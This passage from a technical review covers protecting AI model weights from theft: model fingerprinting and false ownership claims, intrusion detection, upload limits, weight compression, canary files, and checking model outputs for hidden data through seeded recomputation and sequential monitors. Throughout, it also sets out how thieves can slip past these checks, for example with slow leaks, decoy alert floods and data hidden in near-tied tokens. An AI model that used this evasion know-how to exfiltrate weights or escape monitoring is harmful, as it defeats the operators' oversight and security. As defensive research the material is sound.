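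iSeal also depends on the judge and the registration authority being honest and keeping the encoder secret. Their argument that a thief can't reconstruct the encoder covers only a limited number of questions and assumes that the encoder is linear, as it was in most of their experiments. Linear encoders are usually weak as ciphers, because an attacker with enough matching inputs and outputs can solve for them.

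A simpler problem is that the judge's questions aren't in natural language, so a host might refuse them as it would refuse gibberish. An honest service might do the same, so a refusal would be weak evidence that the model was stolen.

Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *From Bits to Beliefs*, tested iSeal on three models while evaluating their own scheme. Before anyone had modified the models, iSeal's success rate was 100 per cent on Qwen3-8B, 90 per cent on Llama3.2-3B and 10 per cent on Llama3-8B. The 10 per cent figure is hard to interpret, because Hong and colleagues may have failed to train the fingerprint properly. They also had an interest in their own scheme doing better than iSeal.

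Their results for merging, which combines the weights of two models, are more informative. iSeal's success rate fell to zero in every merging test, including those on Qwen3-8B, where the fingerprint had worked perfectly before the merge. Merging could therefore give a thief a fairly easy way to remove the fingerprint, although a neutral test would be more convincing.

### Spreading the evidence over many answers

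Hong and colleagues' own scheme, SIMPRINT, uses 192 ordinary questions, each with two possible answers. A secret key determines which answer means 0 and which means 1, and the required answers together encode the owner's registered name. The original model already gives about half of these answers, and the owner edits one of its layers to change the rest.

An error-correcting code expands an eight-character name into 24 characters, and each character takes eight answers to spell. The owner can recover the name as long as

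2e + r ≤ 16

where e is the number of wrong characters and r is the number that the owner can't read. Five wrong and six unreadable characters would be acceptable, for example, but nine wrong ones would not. In one test with an overly strong edit, more than 90 per cent of the individual answers were right, but the check failed because the errors affected too many characters.

With the normal settings, SIMPRINT identified all three models after every fine-tuning, merging, pruning and quantization test. Average benchmark accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. These results are better than iSeal's, and the questions should be harder to filter out. However, the tests mostly covered ordinary modifications and changes to prompts. Nasery and colleagues set a harder test by designing their attacks around each scheme's weaknesses.

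Watermarks spread the evidence too, but they can make the model write badly. Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, repeated an earlier experiment in which the model uses its watermark when writing French. Its accuracy on French benchmarks fell only from 64 to 61 per cent. But when it wrote stories, its perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the wording is, rose from 4.63 to 28.27, and the average score the stories received from a language model grader fell from 7.76 to 3.73. The original experimenters missed this partly because the figure they reported as perplexity was a different quantity.

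Hwang and colleagues found that weakening the watermark helped, but it either still more than doubled perplexity or became too faint to detect reliably. They propose favouring green words only when the original model gives them nearly the same probability as its most likely word. This makes the signal sparser, but the owner can compensate by asking more questions. They report better writing for the same strength of evidence. They tested the watermark against fine-tuning, pruning, quantization and different sampling settings, but a host who studies the watermark, as in Nasery and colleagues' attack, could be a bigger threat.

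### False ownership claims

A dishonest accuser may be able to rig the test, as with the weight fingerprint HuRef. With SIMPRINT, someone who chose the key after questioning a model could relabel the answers to spell any name. Hong and colleagues therefore require the owner to register the name and key with a timestamping service before releasing the model. *Instructional Fingerprinting* likewise recommends registering secret questions with a third party and treating unregistered claims as forged.

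Registration doesn't stop a dishonest developer from preparing a false accusation in advance. *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer who registers a model with test questions that almost any good model would answer the same way, such as asking for the capital of France. When a competitor later releases an independent model, its answers match and the developer accuses the competitor of theft.

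Shao and colleagues demonstrated this on image classifiers, using pictures they altered to be unusually easy to classify. On a set of dog photographs, the average distance between the accuser's model and independent models was 0.131 when measured with ModelDiff, an existing fingerprint. With the altered pictures it fell to 0.093, below the average of 0.108 for real copies. With another fingerprint, Zest, it fell from 0.177 to 0.114, still above the average of 0.095 for real copies, so the attack on Zest was less convincing.

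Shao and colleagues propose targeted fingerprints as a remedy. The owner registers a pattern, such as a sequence of +1s and −1s, then adjusts the test inputs until the original model's outputs produce it. The verifier compares the suspect's outputs with this pattern, not with the original's outputs. Easy questions no longer help a false accuser, because agreement between two models isn't enough. Shao and colleagues report that their versions stopped every false claim they tested, raised no false alarms on independent models and still recognised all the reused ones.

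A target makes false claims harder but doesn't rule them out. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) examined fingerprints made from inputs that are supposed to fool only a model and its copies. A dishonest developer can look for inputs that fool many models in the same way. Wu and colleagues' method uses targets, but their strongest added texts also affected unrelated models, and a false accuser could search for such texts. A verifier should therefore try the registered questions on several models known to be independent, and reject the fingerprint if those models match it too.

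False accusations can also happen by accident. *Holmes* (2025) examined dataset inference, an ownership test that can fail to distinguish models trained on similar data. In one experiment, the test identified each of two image classifiers as stolen from the other, although neither was a copy.

### Fingerprinting a device by its power use

If the suspect model runs on a camera or another small device, an investigator who has the device can also measure its power use. The investigator connects a probe to the processor's power supply, runs the same inputs many times, and averages the measurements to reduce noise. They can then compare the results with measurements from an identical device running the original model.

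A trace may reveal the order and size of the model's layers, because they take different amounts of time and energy. It can also depend on the weights. On many chips, changing more bits from 0 to 1 uses slightly more power, so multiplying an input by one weight may use more power than multiplying it by another. An owner who knows the weights can predict which inputs should use more power at a particular step, and calculate the correlation between the predictions and the measurements:

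r = cov(predicted, measured) / (σ_predicted × σ_measured)

Here cov is the covariance, which measures how much the two rise and fall together, and each σ is a standard deviation. A correlation clearly higher than the correlations between unrelated models would be evidence of copying.

*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021) cites several attacks that use power measurements to recover a hidden model. Checking for one known model should be easier than recovering an unknown one, because the owner has only one set of weights to test. But these attacks don't establish how often two independent models would produce similar power traces, which a court would need to know. Models with the same architecture could look alike in a rough trace, and quantization or a different compiler could make a real copy look different from the original.

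*Ownership Verification of DNN Architectures via Hardware Cache Side Channels* (2021) describes a related method that relies on activity in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory. It verifies ownership of an architecture, so it wouldn't show whether somebody copied the weights. Neither kind of measurement is much use against a thief whose servers are in a private data centre. If an investigator has the device and can read the weights from its memory, comparing them directly would be simpler.

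## What can intrusion detection and prevention see around an AI system?

Intrusion detection can reveal a theft of model weights while the thief is still looking for them or copying them out. It relies on indirect signs, such as a program opening a file it has never opened before, most of which can also have innocent explanations.

### Network sensors and host agents

Scarfone and Mell describe two ways to connect a network sensor. A passive sensor receives a copy of the traffic, for example from a tap on the cable, while the original continues to its destination. An inline sensor sits in the path of the traffic, so every packet has to pass through it.

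An inline sensor can drop suspicious packets or slow down a connection. A passive sensor can raise an alert or try to end a connection by sending each side a message that appears to come from the other, but these messages often arrive too late. Scarfone and Mell therefore recommend inline sensors for organisations that want to block attacks and passive sensors for those that don't. An overloaded inline sensor can delay or drop legitimate traffic, whereas an overloaded passive sensor misses some of the traffic but doesn't interrupt the service.

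Many host agents insert a layer of code, called a shim, between the operating system and the programs that use it. When a program tries to open a file, the shim checks which program and user made the request and whether it is to read, change or run the file. The shim can then refuse the request.

Agents without a shim have to look for traces afterwards, for example by reading logs or by hashing important files every few hours and comparing the results with stored values. Hashing can reveal that somebody has replaced a weight file, but not that somebody has copied it.

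### Rules for known attacks and anomaly detection

The simplest way to detect an attack is to compare each event with a list of known bad ones. The entries on this list are called signatures, but they are unrelated to digital signatures. In Scarfone and Mell's example, a rule flags any e-mail attachment named `freepics.exe`, a filename used by known malware. The rule is accurate and takes little computation, but an attacker can evade it by renaming the file `freepics2.exe`.

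Anomaly detection doesn't require a description of the attack in advance. The system monitors normal activity for days or weeks, builds a profile of it, and reports large departures from the profile. For example, if web traffic usually takes up 13 per cent of a company's internet connection, the system might raise an alert when the share is much higher.

Many products also check whether traffic follows the rules of the protocol it appears to use. A login request with a 1,000-character username is suspicious if real usernames have at most 20 characters.

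Inference servers should be good candidates for anomaly detection because, as Brown and colleagues point out, they do one job, receiving requests and returning answers in a consistent format. However, a language model's resource use varies a lot from moment to moment, which makes an attacker's activity somewhat harder to detect.

Rare but legitimate work causes false alarms. Scarfone and Mell give the example of monthly maintenance that transfers large files and didn't take place while the system was learning its profile of normal activity. A new model release could cause the same problem, because every server suddenly downloads an enormous file. If the system keeps updating its profile, an attacker can start with small transfers and increase them slowly until the system treats them as normal. If an attacker was already active during the learning period, the profile may include the attacker's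 activity from the start.

### What encryption hides

Most AI services encrypt their traffic, so a network sensor between the server and the customer can't read the requests or answers. Scarfone and Mell suggest putting the sensor where the traffic is unencrypted, or using a host agent at one end of the connection.

This helps less if the thief encrypts the weights before sending them. The sensor then finds only random-looking bytes, though these would be suspicious on a connection that should carry ordinary text. The thief can avoid this check by hiding the weights in the model's normal answers.

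Encryption doesn't hide the time of a connection, the addresses at each end, or the number of bytes sent in each direction. Suppose that at three in the morning an inference server connects to an address it has never contacted before, sends 12 gigabytes and receives almost nothing. Brown and colleagues estimate that a typical chatbot user receives about ten pages of text, or 30 kilobytes, a day. The server has sent as much data as 400,000 typical users receive in a day.

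The transfer could still be a legitimate backup to a new storage provider. The destination address may not show whether it is theft, because a thief can rent a machine from a cloud company that many customers use. A patient thief can also send the data in small pieces during working hours. Scarfone and Mell say systems that analyse traffic flows detect sudden, large changes best and are weaker against small, slow attacks.

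Alerts can also arrive too late. When Scarfone and Mell wrote their guide in 2007, network equipment often delivered traffic records in batches every 1 to 30 minutes, and host agents typically sent their alerts every 15 to 60 minutes. Newer products may be faster, but a thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy the 12.1-gigabyte version of gpt-oss-20b in less than two minutes.

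### Where to put the sensors

A company that serves its own model could place sensors at five points along the path of the weights.

| Place | Sensor | Events worth an alert | What it might miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model store | Host agent and access logs | A machine that doesn't serve or build models reads weights; one account reads many models | An employee who steals files they normally use |
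| Build machine, which converts and compiles models | Host agent | An unfamiliar program reads weights; somebody changes the compiler | Malicious weights that the genuine compiler processes normally |
| Cluster network | Passive network sensor | Two machines that don't normally communicate exchange many gigabytes | A copy made during a real model release |
| Inference server | Host agent | An unfamiliar program reads weights; the inference program opens a command shell; the agent stops reporting | An intruder who copies the weights from memory |
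| Internet exit | Inline network sensor | A server contacts a new destination or sends much more data than its customers' requests explain | A slow leak within normal traffic |

A failed signature check at any of these places also deserves an alert.

An unusual process reading the weight files is one of the most useful events to monitor. On an inference server, usually only the inference program needs these files, and it reads them when it starts. The operator can list the few exceptions, such as a backup tool or a program that checks hashes, and have the agent report or block reads by any other program. The list should identify programs by hash as well as name, or an attacker could give a copying tool the inference program's name. Scarfone and Mell warn of a similar weakness in agents that recognise protected files by name, since an attacker may be able to rename the files.

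The rule doesn't help much if the attacker takes over the inference program, because that program is allowed to read the files and already has the weights in memory. The agent might still detect the program starting a command shell, and the sensor at the internet exit might detect the outgoing data. That sensor is on another machine, so it keeps working even if the attacker switches off the agent.

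### A thousand false alerts a day

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts if attacks are rare. Suppose a company's systems record one million events a day, ten of which are malicious. The detector catches 99 per cent of malicious events and has a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent:

true alerts = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

false alerts = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

share of alerts that are true = 9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

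About 1 per cent of these alerts indicate a real attack. If each alert takes five minutes to check, the company needs about 84 hours of work a day to check them all, or ten to eleven people working eight-hour shifts.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that the false-alarm rate is therefore what limits an intrusion detection system. In the example, a detector that caught every attack would add only one true alert every ten days. To make half the alerts true, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.001 per cent, a hundredth of its original value.

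Attackers can deliberately make the problem worse with a technique Scarfone and Mell call blinding. The attacker sends harmless traffic designed to set off many alerts while carrying out the real attack.

Automatic blocking is hard to justify at these rates. If the company blocked every event that raised an alert, it would stop about ten malicious events a day but also interrupt about 1,000 legitimate ones, some of them probably from paying customers. Ignoring the alerts, however, would make the detector pointless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this dilemma and proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise.

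Another option is to block only when two different detectors agree. If their mistakes were independent and each had the error rates above, together they would produce about one false alert a day and catch 98 per cent of malicious events. Real detectors rarely make independent mistakes. For example, an unannounced backup could trigger both the rule about reading weight files and the rule about large transfers.

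The harm from a mistaken block also depends on where it happens. If the system wrongly stops a copy from the model store, an engineer has to approve the transfer and a new server starts a few minutes late. That delay is worth accepting for a chance to stop the theft of a valuable model. Wrongly blocking a customer connection does more harm, and blocking there probably prevents less, because a single connection normally carries little data. So it makes sense to block automatically around the weights, and mostly to send alerts or slow traffic on the customer side.

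Many network sensors have a simulation mode that records what they would have blocked without blocking it. An operator can run a new rule this way for a few weeks, preferably including a model release, and count how often it would have blocked legitimate traffic before letting it block anything.

### Limiting outbound traffic

An operator can also limit how fast data leaves the servers, whether or not any detector has noticed an attack. Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) argues that this suits model weights, whose size RAND also saw as an advantage for the defender. Stolen e-mails or source code might fit within almost any limit. For weights,

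transfer time = model size / usable outbound rate

A one-terabyte model takes a little over two hours to copy at one gigabit per second. If the thief is limited to 5 gigabytes a day, it takes 200 days. Equipment that the thief doesn't control has to enforce the limit, because the thief could remove a limit set on the compromised server. The limit also has to cover all the servers together. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, give the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights, a theft that could finish before anyone can respond. A theft that takes years may yield a model that is no longer worth much.

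Anthropic announced limits on outbound traffic with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, its systems can also block suspicious traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use. The company expected to lower the limits over time, with the goal of making it very difficult to steal the weights undetected, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. Anthropic also requires two people to authorise certain actions, and describes these measures as protection against non-state attackers.

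The main difficulty is that the limit can't be lower than the traffic customers need. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg (2026) guesses that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about a terabyte in size. A limit set at normal traffic would then delay a thief by only one day. These figures are very rough. One commenter on the post estimated between 1 and 10 terabytes for the model and the same range for each data centre's daily text.

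The one-day figure also assumes that the thief can use the entire connection. Another commenter asked whether somebody would notice if every customer request failed for 24 hours. A thief who wants to stay hidden can use only the spare capacity that the operator keeps for busy periods, so the theft would take longer than a day. The one-day figure is still useful as a worst case, because a thief who can finish before anyone responds may not care about being noticed.

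Rinberg proposes compressing the answers before they leave the protected servers, which would let the operator set a lower limit. Language models can compress text well because they are good at predicting the next word. In tests on real chatbot conversations, this reduced the text to 18 per cent of its original size, or 9 per cent when the researchers adapted the compressing model to the topic. The worst-case theft would then take about five or ten days respectively, instead of one. A more extreme method uses a small model to reconstruct the answer by sending yes-or-no questions to a large model. This could in theory extend the time to 250 days, but Rinberg does not consider it ready for use because it fails too often.

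Outbound limits protect small files poorly. Many companies customise an open model with an adapter, a small set of added weights that may be the only secret part. Rinberg calculates that an attacker could send out a 100-megabyte adapter in 2.4 hours under a limit of one gigabyte a day. The limits also don't stop an insider from copying the weights to a portable drive, although some host agents can block such drives.

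### Compressing the weights before stealing them

A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the model's weights. Companies already compress weights for serving, typically from 16 bits per weight to 8 or 4, but the compressed model has to run quickly and accurately. A thief can use a much slower and less accurate method, because they only need to unpack the model once and can repair some of the damage with further training.

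Brown and colleagues built a compression method for this purpose. It divides the weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest match from a shared list. If each group has eight weights and the list has 256 entries, each group takes 8 bits, or one bit per weight, plus the space for the list. The method then compresses the remaining errors in the same way, up to four times. After unpacking the weights, the researchers trained the model on ordinary text and example conversations.

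They tested the repaired models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where guessing scores about 25 per cent. The compression factors below are relative to the usual 16 bits per weight.

| Model | Bits per weight | Compression | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8× | 56.5% | 55.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14× | 56.5% | 54.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28× | 56.5% | 48.4% |
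| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5× | 70.5% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7× | 70.5% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11× | 70.5% | 48.5% |

Qwen2-1.5B lost only 1.6 percentage points when compressed to 1.15 bits. At the same size, AQLM, a leading method designed for ordinary serving, reduced the model to guessing. The repair used one billion tokens, about one seven-thousandth of the model's original training data. Brown and colleagues describe this as 16-fold compression, but 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14.

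The results for Qwen2-7B are much weaker. It lost 22 points at 1.5 bits, and at 3 bits the new method did no better than AQLM. This may be partly because Brown and colleagues repaired it with only 50 million tokens, a twentieth of what they used for the smaller model. Someone who stole a valuable model could pay for far more training.

Brown and colleagues write in their abstract that attackers could achieve 16 to 100 times compression "with minimal trade-offs", but the upper end is an extrapolation. They compressed Llama-3-70B to 0.1 bits per weight, or 160-fold, and found that the average squared error in the weights was very small, but they didn't test whether the compressed model could answer questions. A small average error may also be misleading, because it can simply mean that the original weights were small. The finding is a reason to test large models, but it doesn't establish that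 anyone can steal a frontier model compressed to a hundredth of its size.

The possible compression also depends on which file the thief finds. The 12.1-gigabyte version of gpt-oss-20b already uses between 4 and 5 bits per weight, so reducing it to 1.15 bits would shrink it only about fourfold.

Brown and colleagues calculate the transfer time as

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

M is the size of the model and c is the compression ratio. The denominator is the usable outbound rate in the scenario where the thief receives hidden data through ordinary user accounts. E is the data each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of the data that can carry hidden information.

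The formula is confusing as printed. If c is 16 for sixteenfold compression, multiplying by it makes the theft take 16 times as long, when it should take a sixteenth of the time. The formula is correct only if c is a fraction such as 1/16. The paper's appendix uses 1/32, so the problem is probably in the wording, not the calculations.

The usable outbound rate matters at least as much as compression. Brown and colleagues consider the theft of a model with 1.8 trillion parameters by someone with at most 200,000 accounts, who can hide information in up to a tenth of the data. At those upper limits and with 32-fold compression, they calculate that the theft would take about 188 days if users receive only text, but less than four days if each user also receives one image a day. They therefore suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce images, speech or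 video, so that the language model's outbound connection can have a much lower limit.

A shorter theft also gives the defender fewer chances to notice it. If p is the chance of detection each day and T is the number of days,

P(undetected) = (1 − p)ᵀ

If the daily chance of detection is 1 per cent, a theft that takes 200 days has about a 13 per cent chance of finishing undetected. Sixteenfold compression cuts the time to 12.5 days and raises that chance to about 88 per cent. The 14-fold compression that Brown and colleagues measured gives nearly the same result, about 87 per cent.

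The daily chance of detection is unknown, and it strongly affects whether a theft succeeds. Brown and colleagues assume it is only 0.1 per cent, at which even the 200-day theft would succeed about 82 per cent of the time. They also assume that the chance stays the same however much data the thief sends, although sending more should make the thief easier to detect. Compressing the weights also uses computing power on the compromised server, which a host agent might notice. Brown and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and suggest that a thief could compress the weights in small pieces to keep resource use low.

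They also tried to make weights harder to compress by training Qwen2.5-1.5B so that the rows of its weight matrices resembled each other less. This increased the compressed size by 3 to 10 per cent, which would add a few hours to a three-day theft and is unlikely to make much difference.

Another of their defences periodically transforms the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. It relies on changes to the query and key matrices that a thief could also use to disguise a model from SELF. SELF gets around that disguise by using singular values, and a thief could use them to get around this defence. Brown and colleagues recovered one layer with a small amount of training, but found it much harder to recover a whole model at once. The defence might therefore slow a thief down, but a thief who copies all the weights between two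 transformations avoids it.

### Model files that raise an alarm

A decoy can reduce false alerts because nobody has a legitimate reason to use it. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes how to turn a model file into a decoy, or canary. The method uses Pickle, an older file format that can run code when somebody loads the file.

The defender registers a unique hostname with a monitoring service and inserts a short code snippet into the model file. When somebody loads the model, the code looks up the hostname through DNS, the system that translates names into internet addresses. The monitoring service receives the request and alerts the defender. The model still works normally, so the person who loaded it may not notice anything.

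In NVIDIA's example, the defender names the file `super_secret_model.pkl` and leaves it in a private repository that authorised users are unlikely to explore. An alert months later would suggest that an intruder has access to the repository. Each copy has a unique hostname, so the defender also knows which copy the intruder took. A curious employee could trigger a false alarm, but false alarms should be far rarer than with a system that monitors all traffic.

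The canary sends no alert if the thief never loads the copied file, or loads it on a machine with no access to outside DNS. Blocking that access is a sensible precaution for anyone handling stolen files. An alert may also come only after the thief has moved everything to another machine, so a canary is better at revealing a break-in than at preventing the loss of the real weights.

The method doesn't work with safetensors, the format of the gpt-oss-20b weights, because safetensors files don't run code. NVIDIA recommends safer formats like this one and offers canaries for organisations that still have reasons to support Pickle. An experienced thief might be suspicious of a single Pickle file in a repository where every other model uses safetensors.

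A company that uses only safetensors can still leave a decoy model in its store and set the host agent to raise an alert whenever a program opens it. The alert works even if the thief never loads the model, but only while the agent is still running. The company could also leave a fake password nearby and watch for anyone who tries to use it.

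## Can theft hidden in a model's ordinary answers be detected?

A thief who controls an inference server can hide stolen data in the server's answers to customers, and an accomplice with an ordinary account can recover the data. Hiding a message inside something innocent is called steganography.

Language models are well suited to hiding data in ordinary answers because several next words are often equally acceptable. If a sentence could continue with either "big" or "large", the server's choice between them can stand for a 0 or a 1. The text still reads normally and answers the customer's question.

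An ordinary IDS has little chance of noticing theft hidden in a model's answers, because each answer goes to a real customer over the usual connection and is the usual length. A limit on outgoing traffic still has to let the answers through. Scanning the answers for odd wording doesn't solve the problem either. Rinberg and colleagues cite a 2002 theorem implying that, if standard cryptography is secure, a thief can in principle hide messages so well that any practical test of the text alone flags them barely more often than it flags honest answers.

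### Recomputing the answer

The operator can check the server's answers by running the same model on a separate, trusted machine, a method called inference verification. The system that passes answers to customers records every prompt and answer, along with the versions of the model and code and the random seed, a number that fixes the server's random choices. The trusted machine takes some of these records, recomputes the answers and compares them with the originals token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). If the differences are too large or too frequent, the security team investigates.

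The seed makes this much stricter than judging whether the text looks plausible. Many servers, including those that run vLLM, choose each token with this rule:

chosen token = the token i with the largest ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

ℓᵢ is the model's score for token i, T is the temperature (a setting that controls how random the answers are), and gᵢ is random noise generated from the seed. In this invented example, the text so far is "The cat sat on the", T is 1, and there are only three candidates.

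| Candidate | Model's score | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 5.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| sofa | 4.6 | 0.9 | 5.5 |
| floor | 3.0 | 1.1 | 4.1 |

Someone who doesn't know the seed can't tell whether any of the three words is wrong. Over many seeds, the model would choose "mat" about 55 per cent of the time, "sofa" 37 per cent and "floor" 8 per cent. With this seed, however, only "sofa" is correct, so a server that returns "mat" has broken the rule, even though "mat" is the more likely word.

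The trusted machine feeds the prompt and the recorded answer into the model together, and the model computes the scores at every position in one pass, without writing the answer again. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the throughput of this method at three to five times that of writing new text. Using the recorded answer also prevents one difference from affecting the rest of the comparison. If the two machines wrote their answers separately, and one chose "mat" where the other chose "sofa", everything after that word could differ too.

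### Allowing for honest differences

Even an uncompromised server sometimes returns a different token from the trusted machine. As with compiled models, rounding depends on the order of the calculations, which can change with the number of requests the GPU is processing at once. In an experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, researchers ran one prompt through a large model 1,000 times without random sampling and got 80 different answers.

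Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with the same seed. They arranged the answers as a tree that branches wherever two runs diverge, and about 5 per cent of the points in the tree were branches. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own hardware, only 0.2 per cent of the points were branches.

These honest differences mostly occur when two totals are nearly tied. If the seed had given "mat" noise of 0.499, the totals would have been 5.499 for "mat" and 5.500 for "sofa", and a tiny rounding difference could have reversed their order. The totals in the table are too far apart for the same rounding difference to have any effect.

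Karvonen and colleagues use this in a method called Token-DiFR, which scores each token by the gap

gap = total of the token the trusted machine would choose − total of the token the server returned

If the server and checker choose the same token, the gap is zero. In the example, it is 0.3 for "mat" and 1.4 for "floor". The checker caps very large gaps so that a few outliers don't dominate the average, averages the gaps over many tokens, and compares the result with those from machines known to be honest. In tests, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly between server and checker, and where they differed, usually only two or three tokens were possible.

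Token-DiFR is designed to find any kind of faulty serving, such as when a company serves a cheaper version of a model than it advertises. It could distinguish a 4-bit version of a model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting smaller changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, because the altered model still chose the correct token more than 95 per cent of the time.

The operator has to decide which differences count as normal. For one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, switching from vLLM to Hugging Face's software changed the results about as much as storing some of the model's intermediate values at lower precision. Karvonen and colleagues considered this difference too large to treat as harmless noise and left those runs out of their main results. An operator who accepted such differences would have fewer false alarms, but a thief could hide more stolen data in the model's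 answers.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested a faster check, in which the server sends a compressed record of the model's internal values with each answer. This check needed only two tokens to detect the 4-bit version. It wouldn't stop hidden messages, though, because a compromised server could write any text it liked, run the genuine model over it, and send the correct internal values. Only the seeded comparison tests whether the server followed the rule when choosing the words.

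### How much can a careful thief still send?

A thief who knows about the check can deviate only where the checker would put the difference down to rounding. Rinberg and colleagues calculate how much information those places can carry. If the checker would accept Aₜ different tokens at position t, and the answer has N tokens, the thief can send at most

(log₂ A₁ + log₂ A₂ + … + log₂ A_N) / N bits per token

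Suppose the checker would accept either of two tokens at two positions in a 100-token answer, and only one token at each of the others. The thief can then send at most 2 bits, or 0.02 bits per token. This limit applies to any encoding that uses only accepted tokens, so the defender doesn't have to guess how the thief encodes the data.

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They used 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. Their checker classifies a token as safe if rounding could plausibly explain it. It classifies any other token as suspicious if the token is near the top of the model's own ranking (roughly the top eight in the main results) and as dangerous if it is lower. A choice among eight tokens carries at most 3 bits, so a suspicious token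 can't leak much.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they report that the check would limit a thief to less than 0.5 per cent of the channel, so a theft that took one day without the check would take more than 200 days.

The slowdown depends on how much the thief could have sent without the check. The paper's baseline of about 16 bits per token assumes a thief who picks freely from the model's entire vocabulary. Those answers would be gibberish, and customers would complain. A thief who always picks one of the two most likely tokens sends at most one bit per token. If the 0.5 per cent refers to the 16-bit baseline, as it appears to, the check allows 0.08 bits per token and would slow this more realistic thief by about 12 times rather than 200.

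The false-positive rate is also unclear. The abstract gives it as below 10⁻² (1 per cent), while the introduction gives 10⁻² per cent, which is a hundred times lower. The results don't show which is right, because they give a curve of possible trade-offs between false alarms and leaked information, and the discussion only calls the rate "minimal". The difference matters because these are rates per token. If errors were independent, an honest 500-token answer would have about a 5 per cent chance of containing at least one false flag at the lower rate, and a 99 per cent chance at the higher one.

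The limit on leaked information also depends on several conditions outside the model:

- Every answer that leaves has to appear in the log exactly as the customer received it, and the thief must not be able to alter the log.
- The thief must not know in advance which answers the operator will check.
- The trusted machine has to be free of the same intruder.
- The thief must not be able to send information in some other way, such as by varying the delay between tokens.
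- Neither the thief nor the accomplice may choose the seeds.

The last condition matters because the seed helps determine the words, so somebody who can pick seeds can send a message in answers that follow the rule perfectly. Rinberg and colleagues let outsiders choose seeds in their main description of the threat but rule this out in their appendix. An operator that wants the protection should generate the seeds itself and limit how often the server can restart an answer with a new seed.

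The operator doesn't have to check every answer. If 1 per cent of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The check still has to recognise that answer. If it needs evidence from 100 such answers to do so, the sample has to grow to 12,460 for the same 99 per cent chance of including enough of them.

Some servers run faster by using speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough, which gives a thief more tokens to choose from when hiding data. Rinberg and colleagues tested only ordinary decoding.

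Checking answers after sending them reveals a theft but doesn't stop it. The operator could instead hold each answer until it passes the check, and regenerate any that fail. This would mean checking every answer and making customers wait.

### Adding up evidence over many answers

Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine the scores of many tokens because they didn't want to assume how a thief would spread the data. A patient thief may never return a single token odd enough to justify an alarm. If the operator reacts to weaker signs, honest traffic will eventually set off the alarm. For example, a daily test with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm has a 97 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

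Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, propose a monitor whose chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 1 per cent, however long it runs. The monitor assesses each answer as a whole and counts it as an event if the server returned the wrong token at a position where the right one was clearly ahead of the next-best token. The operator first measures how often honest answers count as events and sets a cautious upper limit, q, on that rate.

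The evidence, M, starts at 1. After each answer, the monitor updates it:

new M = old M × (1 + λ(A − q))

A is 1 if the answer was an event and 0 if it wasn't. λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts. It is positive if events have been more common than q so far, and zero otherwise. The monitor has to set λ before the next answer arrives.

Suppose q is 0.1 and λ stays at 2. An event multiplies the evidence by 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8, and an answer without one multiplies it by 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. If traffic is honest and a tenth of answers contain an event, the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the evidence doesn't grow on average. If a thief's activity raises that share to half, each pair of answers typically multiplies the evidence by 2.8 × 0.8 = 2.24, and the evidence passes 200 by about the fourteenth answer.

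The guarantee works like a rule about gambling. Someone who starts with £1 and plays only fair games, without borrowing, has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching £200. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues raise the alarm when M reaches 200, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.5 per cent. They allow another 0.5 per cent for the possibility that they set q too low.

The real monitor runs seven of these calculations, each with a different definition of "clearly ahead", and averages them, so nobody has to guess in advance whether a thief will cause many small deviations or a few large ones. The least demanding definition counts any mismatch and is nearly useless by itself, because between 41 and 87 per cent of complete honest answers contained at least one mismatch.

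### What the monitor caught

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested two attackers on four models. The weaker attacker doesn't know the seed, so it can't tell which token the rule requires, and it often deviates where the right token was well ahead of the alternatives. The stronger attacker knows the seed and deviates only where tokens are nearly tied, since an honest server might make the same mistake there. This attacker is harder to detect but has fewer places to hide data.

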